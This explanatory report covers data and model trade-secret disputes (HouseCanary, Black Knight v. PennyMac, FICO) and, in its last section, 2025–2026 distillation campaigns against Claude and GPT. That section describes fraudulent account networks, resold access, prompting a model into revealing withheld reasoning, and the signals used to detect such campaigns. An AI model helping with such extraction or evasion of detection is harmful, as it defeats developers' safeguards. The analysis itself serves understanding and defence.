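The second trial lasted nearly four weeks. On 6 March 2026, the jury awarded HouseCanary $175 million for its trade secrets. It also found that Amrock had breached both the 2013 non-disclosure agreement and the 2015 licence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rocket Cos. Unit Faces $175 Million Trade Secrets Verdict* (2026). The jury found that Amrock had committed fraud, and acted with malice, when it promised HouseCanary a licence to its historical appraisals. The allegation about that promise was one of the fraud allegations that the appeal court had said could be independent of the trade secret claim.

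The new award is about a quarter of the first, mostly because the first included large punitive damages. Compensation alone fell by only 26%. A finding of malice can support punitive damages in Texas, but Susman Godfrey (2026), HouseCanary's law firm, mentioned no punitive damages when it announced the verdict. It said only that the court had yet to add nearly ten years of interest and legal fees, which HouseCanary expects to bring the total to about $260 million. Before those additions, the award is $26.6 million less than the contract damages HouseCanary could have sought without a second trial.

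HouseCanary has not yet been able to collect any of this money. It defaulted on a $30 million loan that fell due in January 2026, and on 22 September it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises. A lender had scheduled a sale for that day of nearly all HouseCanary's assets, excluding the company's claims against Amrock. Chief executive Chris Rediger said in a court filing that the company needed time to collect the jury's award.

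*HouseCanary Files for Bankruptcy, Court Approves Requested Relief* (Williams, 2026) quotes a Rocket Close spokesperson, who responded that HouseCanary had "confused a disputed jury award with money in the bank". As of 24 September, the trial court had not entered a judgment on the verdict and was still considering legal challenges to it. Rocket Close said it would appeal against any unfavourable judgment. HouseCanary has also sued two related companies, Rocket Mortgage and Rocket Homes, for trade secret misappropriation, but that case was on hold when Rocket filed its annual report in March.

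## Black Knight v. PennyMac: a breach of contract without a stolen trade secret

This dispute was over mortgage-servicing software, not a machine-learning model. Black Knight, which owned the software, accused its customer PennyMac of using its access to build a replacement. In 2023 an arbitrator found that PennyMac had not misappropriated any trade secret, but still awarded Black Knight about $150 million for breach of contract. The HouseCanary juries had found both misappropriation and breach of contract, so the PennyMac award shows more clearly what a contract can achieve without trade secret law.

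### The software and the 2008 agreement

A mortgage servicer collects borrowers' payments, passes the money to the loans' owners, pays property tax and insurance bills, and deals with borrowers who fall behind. Black Knight's MSP system automates this work in separate modules. At the end of 2018, servicers used it for 32.1 million of the 51.8 million first mortgages in the United States, or 62%, according to PennyMac's *Antitrust Complaint* (2019).

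Black Knight hosted MSP itself, and PennyMac said it never had access to the source code. But customers could see MSP's results and read Navigator, an electronic manual describing its files, data fields and transaction codes. They could also connect their own programs to MSP.

PennyMac, a mortgage lender and servicer, signed up in April 2008, the year of its founding. Black Knight's *Form 8-K* (2019), which includes its complaint against PennyMac, describes the promises in the contract and how PennyMac allegedly broke them:

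| What PennyMac agreed | What Black Knight alleged |
|---|---|
| Not to make copies or similar versions of MSP | PennyMac built modules that mirrored MSP's structure |
| Not to give third parties access | At least five developers from an outside firm had access |
| To use MSP only to process its own loans | PennyMac used MSP to test its replacement |
| Not to create derivative works | The replacement was a derivative work |
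| Not to reverse engineer MSP | PennyMac extracted details of how MSP worked from the manual and from customer support |
| To process all its loans on MSP | PennyMac switched off MSP modules and used its own |

The contract did not prohibit PennyMac from learning about mortgage servicing or writing software. Proskauer notes that it exempted independently developed information from confidentiality. Much therefore depended on where PennyMac's developers got their knowledge.

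### Building a replacement while still a customer

PennyMac said it began writing its own modules in 2011 because MSP was more than 50 years old, expensive and lacked features. More than 150 of these modules eventually made up its Servicing Systems Environment (SSE). PennyMac said Black Knight knew about this work and encouraged customers to build additions to MSP. Black Knight said PennyMac had kept its real aim secret. In February 2018 PennyMac's two most senior executives wrote that they looked forward to many more years working together, and in April PennyMac told Black Knight that it planned to leave.

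Black Knight believed that PennyMac had run its new modules alongside MSP and adjusted them until the results matched. This resembles model extraction, because each loan processed by MSP works as a query. Suppose a borrower owes $3,600 a year in property tax and $1,200 for insurance. A new module divides the $4,800 total by 12 and calculates a monthly payment of $400, but MSP calculates $466.67. The extra $66.67 a month comes to $800 over a year, which is two months' worth of bills. The developer can guess that MSP builds up a two-month reserve, then check the guess on a loan with different bills.

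Comparing two systems this way is also a sensible precaution before moving people's mortgages from one to the other. PennyMac said regulators and investors would require extensive testing before a servicer changed a major system. A contract that forbids customers from using the old system for such tests protects the owner's design but also makes switching harder.

Black Knight's usage records were ambiguous evidence of copying. In some months of 2018 and 2019, PennyMac processed tens of millions of transactions for fewer than two million loans, which is more than one per loan per day. Black Knight considered this far above normal and attributed it to testing. But a customer with 150 modules exchanging data with MSP might generate heavy traffic without any testing. Black Knight also did this analysis after it knew about the project. The outside developers' access was easier to interpret because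 the contract restricted who could use the system, regardless of what they did with it.

PennyMac switched to SSE on 31 October 2019, the day its MSP contract expired.

### The arbitrator's rulings

Black Knight sued PennyMac in a Florida court on 5 November 2019, seeking more than $340 million, ownership of SSE and an injunction restricting its use. PennyMac filed an antitrust suit in California the next day. Black Knight argued that PennyMac had given up its right to arbitrate by suing in California, but in March 2020 the Florida court sent Black Knight's case to arbitration, as the contract required. PennyMac then dropped the California suit and brought its antitrust claims into the arbitration, according to Black Knight's *BKI 10Q 2023Q1* (2023).

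The arbitrator, David Lichter, held a 26-day hearing and issued a 185-page award on 28 November 2023. In rulings that PennyMac later filed in court, he rejected Black Knight's trade secret claim in full, as well as its argument that PennyMac had breached the contract by misappropriating trade secrets. But he found that PennyMac had breached the contract in its use of other confidential information.

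The published rulings don't identify that information or explain why it fell short of a trade secret. But a contract can cover material that trade secret law does not, such as routine details in a manual marked confidential. For example, if a developer could have learned the two-month reserve rule from published regulations, the rule would not be a trade secret, but copying it from a confidential manual might still save time and breach the contract.

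Inman's *Black Knight awarded $155.2M in PennyMac trade secrets lawsuit* (2023) reports that PennyMac told investors Lichter had concluded "(wrongfully in our view)" that access to MSP let it develop SSE faster. He therefore compensated Black Knight for losing a customer early. Black Knight did not have to show that PennyMac could never have built SSE without Black Knight's information.

### Six years of avoided licence fees

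Contract damages normally aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promises. If PennyMac had done so, it could still have built a servicing system, but it would have taken longer and kept paying for MSP in the meantime. Lichter awarded Black Knight the profit it would have made from those fees between November 2019 and November 2025.

Suppose an owner charges a customer $30 million a year and spends $5 million a year serving it, for a profit of $25 million. The customer breaches the contract, finishes its own system in 2019 and stops paying. The loss depends on when it would have finished without the breach:

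| Finish date without the breach | Time saved | Owner's lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None | None |
| 2021 | 2 years | $50 million |
| 2025 | 6 years | $150 million |

The actual award was close to the figure in the last row. Lichter first set it at $155,230,792, which accidentally covered 74 months instead of 72. In January 2024 he removed $4,998,914 for the two extra months, leaving $150,231,878, or an average of $25 million a year. He also added almost $7 million in interest.

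The total is plausible given what PennyMac had been paying. Black Knight received about $24.8 million from PennyMac in the first nine months of 2019 for MSP and some related products, or about $33 million a year. Six years at that rate would be $198 million. The award was about three-quarters of that, and a lower figure is expected because the award covered profit, not revenue.

The six years are harder to check. If PennyMac started in 2011, as it said, SSE took about eight years to build. Under the award's six-year figure, it would otherwise have taken about 14. Nobody can observe how long the slower project would have taken, yet each year added or removed changes the award by about $25 million. Two of the six years were still in the future when Lichter ruled.

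The calculation also assumes that PennyMac would have stayed with MSP while it finished its own system. In a competitive market, PennyMac might have switched to another supplier after a year or two, which would have ended Black Knight's loss. Black Knight's dominance makes the assumption more believable, but that dominance also helped PennyMac's antitrust case.

### Why an owner might call this a partial defeat

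Black Knight recovered less than half of the $340 million it had sought. Lichter refused to give it ownership of SSE under the contract's derivative-works clause. He also dismissed its request for an injunction as moot, because Black Knight had made that request under Florida's trade secret statute and its trade secret claim had failed. PennyMac remained free to use SSE, improve it and sell it to other servicers.

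In effect, the damages set a price for breaking the contract's ban. PennyMac paid roughly the profit Black Knight would have made by keeping it as a customer until late 2025, but had its own system during those six years. PennyMac said SSE had cut its servicing cost per loan by 30%, according to Inman. Analysts at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods estimated the charge at roughly 4% of PennyMac's book value, National Mortgage News reported. A company that expected similar savings might knowingly break such a contract and treat the damages as a development cost.

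The award, $158.4 million with interest, was still large enough to deter many customers, and a smaller servicer might not have survived it. A customer planning a breach also can't know how many years of fees an arbitrator will count, or whether the owner will get an injunction as well.

### The antitrust claim

PennyMac argued that Black Knight used its contracts to keep customers from becoming competitors. US antitrust law allows a company to dominate a market by offering a better product, but not to maintain a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals.

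According to PennyMac, large servicers had to build additions to MSP because it lacked features they needed. The additions worked with MSP, so each one made switching more expensive. Those servicers were also the most likely source of a rival system because they understood the work and could afford to build one. Black Knight's annual report named its clients' internal technology departments among its competitors.

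PennyMac said several contract terms kept those clients from competing:

- The exclusivity clause required a client to process all its loans on MSP.
- Broad confidentiality terms hindered outside developers from testing a replacement against MSP.
- Ownership terms let Black Knight claim software that a client had written itself.

PennyMac also accused Black Knight of punishing it for leaving. It said Black Knight would renew PennyMac's licences for other products only if it kept MSP for at least five more years and abandoned its own modules. It also said that, from April 2019, Black Knight repeatedly demanded at least $100 million. Black Knight said its restrictions were needed to protect software that had taken decades and great expense to develop.

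Lichter ruled that Black Knight had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. He awarded PennyMac no damages but granted an injunction. PennyMac's *PFSI 10Q 2024Q2* (2024) reports that the injunction bars Black Knight from claiming any part of SSE, preventing PennyMac from selling it, or enforcing exclusivity clauses against any Black Knight client. The ban on enforcing exclusivity may matter most to other servicers, which can now move some loans to another system and test it before leaving MSP altogether.

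According to PennyMac, the injunction does not stop Black Knight from enforcing its confidentiality terms or its ban on reverse engineering. Those terms restrict how a client builds a competing system, whereas exclusivity prevents a client from using one, however it was built. FICO's licences raise a similar antitrust question about credit scores.

### How each company described the award

Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, bought Black Knight in September 2023. ICE's *ICE Awarded $155 Million For PennyMac Misuse of Black Knight Confidential Information* (2023) presented the result as a victory over unauthorised use. In it, ICE promised to keep seeking protection for trade secrets and confidential information, but did not mention that the trade secret claim had failed or that Black Knight had lost on antitrust.

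PennyMac's *Form 8-K* (2023) emphasised that SSE remained its property, "free and clear of any restrictions on use". A spokeswoman told National Mortgage News that the rulings confirmed PennyMac's "right to innovate". Each company described part of the award accurately. PennyMac could keep using SSE even though it had breached its contract in developing it, and ICE's damages were for that breach, not for theft of a trade secret.

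The companies then disagreed about how much of the award to publish. ICE wanted to keep the terms of the antitrust injunction confidential. PennyMac replied that other MSP customers could not benefit from an injunction they didn't know about. Neither side tried to overturn the award. PennyMac paid in full on 14 February 2024, and the Florida court confirmed the award a month later.

PennyMac said in its *Form 8-K* (2024) that it would "aggressively pursue" ways to earn more from SSE. The period covered by the damages ended in November 2025, and PennyMac is still expanding the system. Lee (2026) reported in *PennyMac jumps on voice agents with Amazon partnership* that a deal with Amazon would speed up the system's development. Two months later, Sinnock (2026) reported in *Early adopters of new VA partial claim process share tips* that PennyMac said having its own system had given it a head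 start in adopting a new process for veterans' mortgages.

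## FICO's licences: from banning reverse engineering to banning equivalent scores

Black Knight's contract restricted how PennyMac could build a rival system, and FICO's contracts with lenders place similar restrictions on building rival credit scores. Customers suing FICO say its contracts with the three big US credit bureaus go further and stop the bureaus from selling any score too similar to FICO's, even one they built independently.

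### Who holds the model and who holds the files

FICO writes the scoring models but has no credit files of its own. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion hold the files, run FICO's models on them, sell the scores to lenders and pay FICO a royalty on each one.

The *Analytic Products and Services Master Contract Agreement* (1988), an early contract between Equifax and Fair Isaac (FICO's legal name), divided the work between the two companies. Equifax supplied free samples of its records, and FICO used them to develop scorecards, which are tables of points for the facts in a credit file. Equifax then wrote the scoring software to FICO's specifications, including the part that selects reason codes, and installed it on its own system. FICO owned the scorecards and the software. The contract left both companies free to offer competing products.

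A bureau that runs the model is better placed to copy it than an outsider using a prediction API. It can add one late payment to a real credit file, run the software again, and repeat such tests as often as it likes. Query limits and detectors like PRADA offer little protection when the bureau controls the computer running the model.

A lender can't alter a credit file, but it sees many of them. It typically buys each score with its reason codes and the credit report behind it. It may also buy new scores for existing borrowers, which show how changes in their files affect their scores. Suppose a borrower's card balances fall from 60% of her limits to 20% in a month, little else changes, and her score rises from 690 to 720. The lender learns that the fall in balances raised her score by about 30 points. With a million borrowers, it would find similar before-and-after pairs for most of the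 facts that FICO's score uses.

FICO's models are harder to copy than a single table of points because they sort people into segments, each with its own scorecard. The same fall in balances might earn a borrower in another segment only 15 points. Anyone copying the model would have to work out the segments too, but a large lender might have enough credit files to do so.

### What lenders promise

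Lenders accept FICO's terms through the company that supplies their scores. Two published versions of these terms differ in how much they forbid. One is Agility Credit's *Terms Applicable to FICO® Scores Additional*, which covers scores from Equifax. The other is FinThrive's *Fair Isaac Scores*, an addendum to a customer agreement.

| Conduct | Agility Credit | FinThrive |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering or reverse engineering the scores or models | Banned | Banned |
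| Using the scores to develop, benchmark or calibrate a model | Banned | Banned |
| Using a score more than once | Banned | Banned |
| Emulating what the scores do | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Storing scores | Not mentioned | Only for regulatory compliance |
| Any other use that may lead the customer to replace FICO scores | Not mentioned | Banned |

The ban on model development covers training a copy on credit reports and the scores that came with them. A lender would break FinThrive's limits on reuse and storage sooner, once it had saved a million scores as training data, even if it never finished a model. FinThrive's addendum also lets FICO inspect a customer's records and systems on site, whereas HouseCanary could not see what Amrock did with its reports after downloading them.

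Read literally, the ban on emulation could cover a model that a lender trained only on its own repayment records, because that model would also rank borrowers by risk. FICO probably didn't intend this, since the addendum lets customers use scores calculated from old, anonymised files to test whether FICO scores would improve their own custom models.

The ban on uses that may lead to replacement is also hard to apply, because a customer is allowed to use those old files to compare FICO's predictions with another score's, and that comparison could obviously lead the customer to switch. The specific permission should prevail over the general ban, but a cautious lender might ask for written confirmation.

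Both versions let FICO enforce the terms itself, although the lender's contract is with the supplier. FinThrive's addendum normally rules out claims for lost profits, but not for violations of FICO's intellectual property rights, which include using the scores in breach of the terms. A lender that built a replacement this way could therefore face a claim for years of lost fees, as PennyMac did. FICO's and the supplier's combined liability to the customer is generally limited to $10,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

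### FICO's failed lawsuit over VantageScore

The bureaus had reason to want their own scores, because royalties to FICO were a large part of their costs. Each had developed one, but few lenders switched. They preferred FICO because it offered a version adapted to each bureau's data. FICO had more than 94% of sales of scores to businesses between 2005 and 2007, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *Fair Isaac Corporation v. Experian Information Solutions Inc* (2009).

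In July 2005 the bureaus set up a joint team to build a score that would work on all three sets of files. The team started from the algorithms in Experian's existing score and finished by January 2006. The bureaus announced VantageScore in March and owned it in equal shares.

FICO sued in October 2006, alleging antitrust violations, false advertising and infringement of its trademark in the 300–850 score range, although VantageScore then ran from 501 to 990. In April 2007 it added claims that TransUnion had broken its contracts and misappropriated trade secrets. FICO dropped the trade secret claim when a judge ordered it to identify those secrets in writing.

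FICO's contract claim relied on broad wording. TransUnion had agreed not to copy FICO's models or "in any way duplicate" them, in whole or in part, and the contracts defined the models to include any ideas derived from them. FICO argued that this covered even publicly known ideas. It complained that VantageScore, like FICO's models, sorted people into segments with separate scorecards, gave similar reasons for low scores and used a three-digit number.

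Judge Ann Montgomery rejected the claim in July 2009. The same contracts allowed TransUnion to offer competing scores, and she reasoned that this permission would mean nothing if TransUnion couldn't use standard methods. FICO's reading would have barred TransUnion from using logistic regression or counting how often somebody had been more than 90 days late with a payment. FICO's expert suggested scoring people on their education or type of employer instead, but admitted that nobody had tried his alternatives in a commercial score.

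Because FICO had dropped its trade secret claim, Montgomery also had to treat the shared features as common knowledge in the industry. PennyMac's case ended differently because the arbitrator found misuse of confidential information.

Her ruling left open whether FICO could have won with a different contract. She said two earlier cases were different because their contracts expressly restricted competition and FICO's did not. But she doubted whether any contract could let FICO stop TransUnion from using non-confidential information to compete.

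Montgomery dismissed FICO's antitrust and advertising claims too, which left the trademark claims for a jury. Equifax had left the case in 2008 after making a marketing agreement with FICO, as Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported. In November 2009 the jury found for Experian and TransUnion, deciding that the range 300–850 merely described FICO's scores. In 2011 an appeals court upheld the verdict and the rulings on antitrust and advertising.

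### The No Equivalent Products clause

FICO signed new contracts with Experian and Equifax in 2013 and with TransUnion in 2015. Lenders and other businesses that buy FICO scores later sued over three clauses in these contracts. *In re FICO Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2024) sets out their allegations. The contracts are confidential, so the plaintiffs relied on what TransUnion had revealed in an earlier dispute with FICO.

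The No Equivalent Products clause, as they describe it, prohibits a bureau from developing or distributing a score that is "aligned to the odds-to-score relationship" of a FICO product or that shares more than a limited number of FICO's reason codes.

Odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. The odds-to-score relationship states which odds go with each score. On this invented scale, every 40 points double the odds:

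| Score | Odds of repayment | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 660 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 700 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 740 | 40 to 1 | 2.4% |

As a formula, the score is 700 + 40 × log₂(odds / 20).

Suppose a bureau builds a model from its own files without using any FICO scores, and the model estimates that an applicant has a 4.8% risk of default. The bureau must then choose a three-digit score for that risk. If it chooses 700 and uses the same formula for everyone else, its score is aligned with FICO's and the bureau couldn't sell it. With the same model, it could sell a score that reported that risk as 600, because that score wouldn't be aligned with FICO's.

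Two aligned scores can differ for the same person. One applicant might get 740 from FICO and 660 from the bureau, while another gets the reverse. The scores are still aligned if, under each of them, about one in 21 borrowers with a 700 defaults.

The test can also miss a real copy. A bureau that copied FICO's model perfectly and added 50 points to every result would rank all borrowers exactly as FICO does. But a score of 700 would correspond to odds of about 8 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, so the copy arguably wouldn't be aligned. The test does prevent a score that lenders can substitute for FICO's without changing anything else. A lender that approves applicants from 660 upward could keep that cut-off with an aligned score, but would have to raise it to 710 with the copy.

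FICO could reasonably object that alignment rarely happens by accident. To match FICO's scale, a bureau would normally have to measure how often people with each FICO score default, and so would be using FICO's scores to make a substitute. But in this example the bureau would need only two numbers, the odds at 700 and the 40 points that double them, and it could not learn from them how FICO judges a credit file.

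Under the other test, the plaintiffs say, a score fails if its reason codes match 20% or more of those FICO uses. An independent score could easily reach 20%, because most credit scores take account of late payments, high balances and short credit histories. A rival also has limited room to change its codes, because US lenders must give reasons that reflect the factors they scored. How easily a score fails depends largely on whether codes "match" when they have the same meaning or only when they use the same words.

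Unlike the arbitrary insurer codes in Compulife's case, a shared code for "too many late payments" is poor evidence of copying.

The clause would give FICO much of what it had failed to win in court. After the 2009 verdict, a rival could use the 300–850 range, but a bureau bound by the clause couldn't sell a score in which those numbers meant the same as FICO's. FICO may have written the clause in response to that defeat. The dates are consistent with this, but the ruling on the later contracts doesn't establish the motive.

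### The November 2024 ruling

The plaintiffs' account of the contracts came from FICO's 2017 lawsuit against TransUnion over royalties. TransUnion responded with antitrust claims, a judge allowed them to proceed in 2019, and the companies settled. Sky Federal Credit Union filed the first customer lawsuit in April 2020.

On 24 November 2024, Judge Edmond Chang let the customers' monopolisation claims against FICO proceed. The customers must prove that FICO has monopoly power and that it kept that power by harming competition. FICO's former finance chief had said its market share was above 90%, and the company did not dispute its power in the overall market for scores sold to businesses.

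| Clause | What the plaintiffs allege | What FICO answers | What Chang decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Equivalent Products | It keeps the bureaus from selling similar scores | It exempts VantageScore | Together with the royalty clause, enough for the case to proceed |
| Dynamic Royalty Schedule | FICO charges seven times the usual rate when a lender checking whether a consumer prequalifies also buys another score | The rate applies to showing consumers any score online, so it isn't a penalty | Together with the clause on equivalent products, enough for the case to proceed |
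| Level Playing Field | FICO promised not to charge any bureau more than another, in exchange for the other two clauses | The new complaints didn't fix the flaws in the old ones | A standard term that doesn't plausibly show a conspiracy |

Chang dismissed all claims against the bureaus and barred the plaintiffs from refiling them. He found it implausible that the bureaus had conspired to protect FICO, because they had invested heavily in VantageScore and FICO had repeatedly sued them. He also dismissed the claims that FICO's agreements with the bureaus unlawfully restrained trade.

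As judges do at this stage, the judge assumed that the alleged facts were true and asked whether they could support a claim. He did not rule that any clause was illegal or that the plaintiffs had described the contracts correctly.

FICO gave Chang a copy of one TransUnion contract and conceded that it contained the words the plaintiffs quoted. But in the same contract, TransUnion stated that, to its knowledge, neither VantageScore 3.0 nor any score it had already announced and put on sale was a competing product. FICO also argued that the clause restricted only scores that TransUnion developed itself, and exempted those from VantageScore Solutions (the bureaus' joint company) and other outside suppliers.

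If the clause exempted every score from VantageScore Solutions, the plaintiffs' main example would be wrong, because the bureaus could sell a VantageScore on which 700 meant the same risk as on FICO's scale. If it exempted only version 3.0, the bureaus would be protected only until they needed a new version. Chang thought permission to sell 3.0 showed little about how freely TransUnion could compete, let alone the other two bureaus. He put off interpreting the contract until both sides had more evidence.

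The case would be much weaker if a start-up with 2% of the market demanded the same promise from a bureau, because the start-up would have no monopoly to maintain. Lenders' promises are also easier to defend than the alleged clause, at least where they stop a lender from using FICO's own scores to build a replacement. Similar bans imposed by developers of large AI models are easier to defend for the same reason. The alleged clause is harder to justify as protection against copying because it bans equivalent scores even if the bureau took nothing from FICO.

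FICO may still win because the plaintiffs sued late. The time limit for antitrust claims is four years, and FICO signed the last of the three contracts in 2015, five years before the first lawsuit. Chang held that the plaintiffs might overcome the time limit if FICO had concealed its conduct or continued it, but allowed FICO to raise the point again.

In May 2024 FICO also objected to requests for confidential settlement records, calling them "sideshows", according to Law360's *Sky Federal Credit Union v. Fair Isaac Corporation*. In July 2026 it told investors that the remaining claims were still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and that it would defend itself vigorously.

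### Competition between the two scores in 2026

Regulators have changed the market faster than the courts have. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many US mortgages from lenders, long relied on an older FICO score called Classic FICO. On 4 September 2026 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, allowed every lender that sells them mortgages to use VantageScore 4.0 instead. A trial with 50 lenders had started in May.

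Alignment matters because the two companies adjust the price of a loan according to the borrower's score. Lenders originally had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore first, which suggests that the companies considered a given VantageScore riskier than the same FICO score. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that one lender had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. The deduction would have reduced the 708 to 688, still 46 points above the FICO score. But a gap for a few borrowers doesn't show that the scales differ, because two aligned models can give the same person different scores.

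Since 1 October, the same price table has applied to both scores without a deduction. If the 20 points reflected a real difference in risk, a borrower with a VantageScore of 700 now gets a price meant for a safer borrower. On the invented scale above, her risk of default would be 6.6%, not 4.8%. The change makes the two scores interchangeable for pricing these mortgages, whether or not they are aligned, which removes much of the commercial advantage that a ban on aligned scores would give FICO.

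Lenders have started to switch to VantageScore. In September, 37% of the conventional mortgage applications created in Fannie Mae's system included a VantageScore 4.0, but many of these may also have included a FICO score. Rocket Mortgage plans to prefer VantageScore for eligible loans that it makes directly to consumers. PennyMac also accepts VantageScore, but requires both scores on loans it buys from other lenders.

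VantageScore is also much cheaper, at $0.99 according to Ehsan (2026) in *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing*. FICO charges lenders in its preferred programme $10 for Classic FICO and the newer 10T score together. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, is moving toward adopting 10T in 2027, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have not yet done so, according to Sinnock (2026) in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*.

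In spring 2026 FICO's managers expected not to lose market share to VantageScore, according to Stock Analysis' *Fair Isaac Earnings Call Transcripts*. By November the company had stopped giving investors a forecast. It has also begun licensing its scores directly to firms that resell credit reports, so it depends less on the bureaus for distribution.

FICO says it earned its position. On an earnings call published by AlphaStreet, it said that mortgage lenders freely chose its score before Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required it, and that the bureaus gave VantageScore away for years outside the mortgage market. If so, offering a free alternative was not enough to displace FICO. That supports FICO's claim that lenders value its scores, but contracts or official requirements that made switching difficult could also explain it.

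Consumer groups doubt that VantageScore is real competition. In October 2026, the National Consumers League objected in *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (2026) that the three credit bureaus own VantageScore and had all cut its price to about $1 at the same time. The groups want Congress to stop Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from relying on scores owned by a national credit bureau. The housing regulator's director, Bill Pulte, has also called the bureaus "cartel-like", while their trade group says they operate legally, according to *Pulte* (Sinnock, 2026). A lender that drops FICO to save $9 must still buy the credit report from the bureaus, and the groups complain that nobody outside can see how the bureaus set that price.

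## The 2025–2026 distillation campaigns: bans and monitoring of large language models

FICO's terms forbid lenders to use its scores to develop their own models. Companies that make large language models, such as OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude), impose a similar ban on their customers. These models learn from huge quantities of text and answer requests written in ordinary language. Many fintech products run on one, so the ban can bind a lender or insurer that has never considered itself a rival of an AI company.

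In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of breaking the ban with about 200 million queries. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on how they detected such copying and how much they reduced it. Nothing comparable came out of the financial disputes, where Compulife learned about NAAIP from a customer and HouseCanary's best evidence was Amrock's own emails.

### What the terms forbid

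Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms barred customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's terms that year barred its customers from using its models' output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". A new OpenAI usage policy took effect on 20 November 2026. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), it restricts the use of OpenAI's models and their output to train replacement models, and requires approval for intermediaries that provide access.

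Suppose a lender pays for GPT to sort customers' bank transactions into categories such as rent, wages and gambling. It saves 200,000 answers, trains a small model on them and stops paying for GPT. The small model replaces GPT only for this task, but a ban on replacement models could still cover it. OpenAI's 2023 business terms made an exception for models that classify data, provided the customer didn't sell or distribute them. A lender relying on that exception should check that its current contract still contains it.

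A ban on competing products also covers more of finance as AI companies expand into it. A notice alongside Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) advertises new tools for financial services and insurance firms. An insurance start-up that trains a claims assistant on Claude's answers and sells it to insurers may therefore be competing with Anthropic.

The practical risk to small firms has been low so far. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that smaller model builders had faced no action, although the terms had for years forbidden distillation for competitive purposes.

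### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each exchange is one query, made up of a prompt and Claude's answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the laboratories had gone through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven companies.

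| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran its own reseller through a shell company |
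| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought other users' exchanges |

The totals can mislead because they cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, and Alibaba about 1.6 million a day over three months. Not every exchange became training data, as some were used to grade or clean data that the laboratory already had. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown them Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training.

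That last practice should worry a fintech that picks a model for its low price. According to Anthropic, relayed sessions exposed names, email addresses, company data and working passwords. A lender could have sent its borrowers' details to a company it had no contract with.

Most of the campaigns sought Claude's reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it answers. Anthropic and OpenAI show customers only a summary of this text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described an operation that had been trying to extract hidden reasoning since early July. The operators had manipulated OpenAI's model into reproducing text it was supposed to withhold, without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*,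 reported that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

Three US agencies made broader accusations that month. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named StepFun and five companies that also appear on Anthropic's list. The agencies said all six had broken the American developers' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

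Part of the advisory can't be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1. The mistake doesn't refute the wider accusation, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of every detail in Anthropic's account.

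None of the three laboratories Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned in September of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain China's AI models.

### The signals that gave the campaigns away

The exchanges reported in February average about 700 per account, which an enthusiastic programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a cap on each account would have missed much of the copying. Alibaba's accounts were busier, averaging about 850 exchanges a day each at the peak of its campaign.

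Anthropic looked for links between supposedly unrelated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and their traffic followed identical patterns with coordinated timing. To identify who ran each campaign, Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Timing also helped identify MiniMax, which redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

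The prompts were further evidence because they were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as programming. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give its complete reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that such a prompt may seem harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts were suspicious.

A fintech's software could easily produce the repetition in that pattern. A program that analyses loan applications may send the same instructions thousands of times a day, changing only the applicant's data. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence of copying. Coordination between accounts opened under different names is much stronger evidence, because an honest business has little reason to pose as several hundred unrelated customers.

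The three agencies advised developers to run simpler checks for heavy use relative to a customer's subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and ordinary accounts with as much traffic as a large company.

### Account checks, classifiers and hidden reasoning

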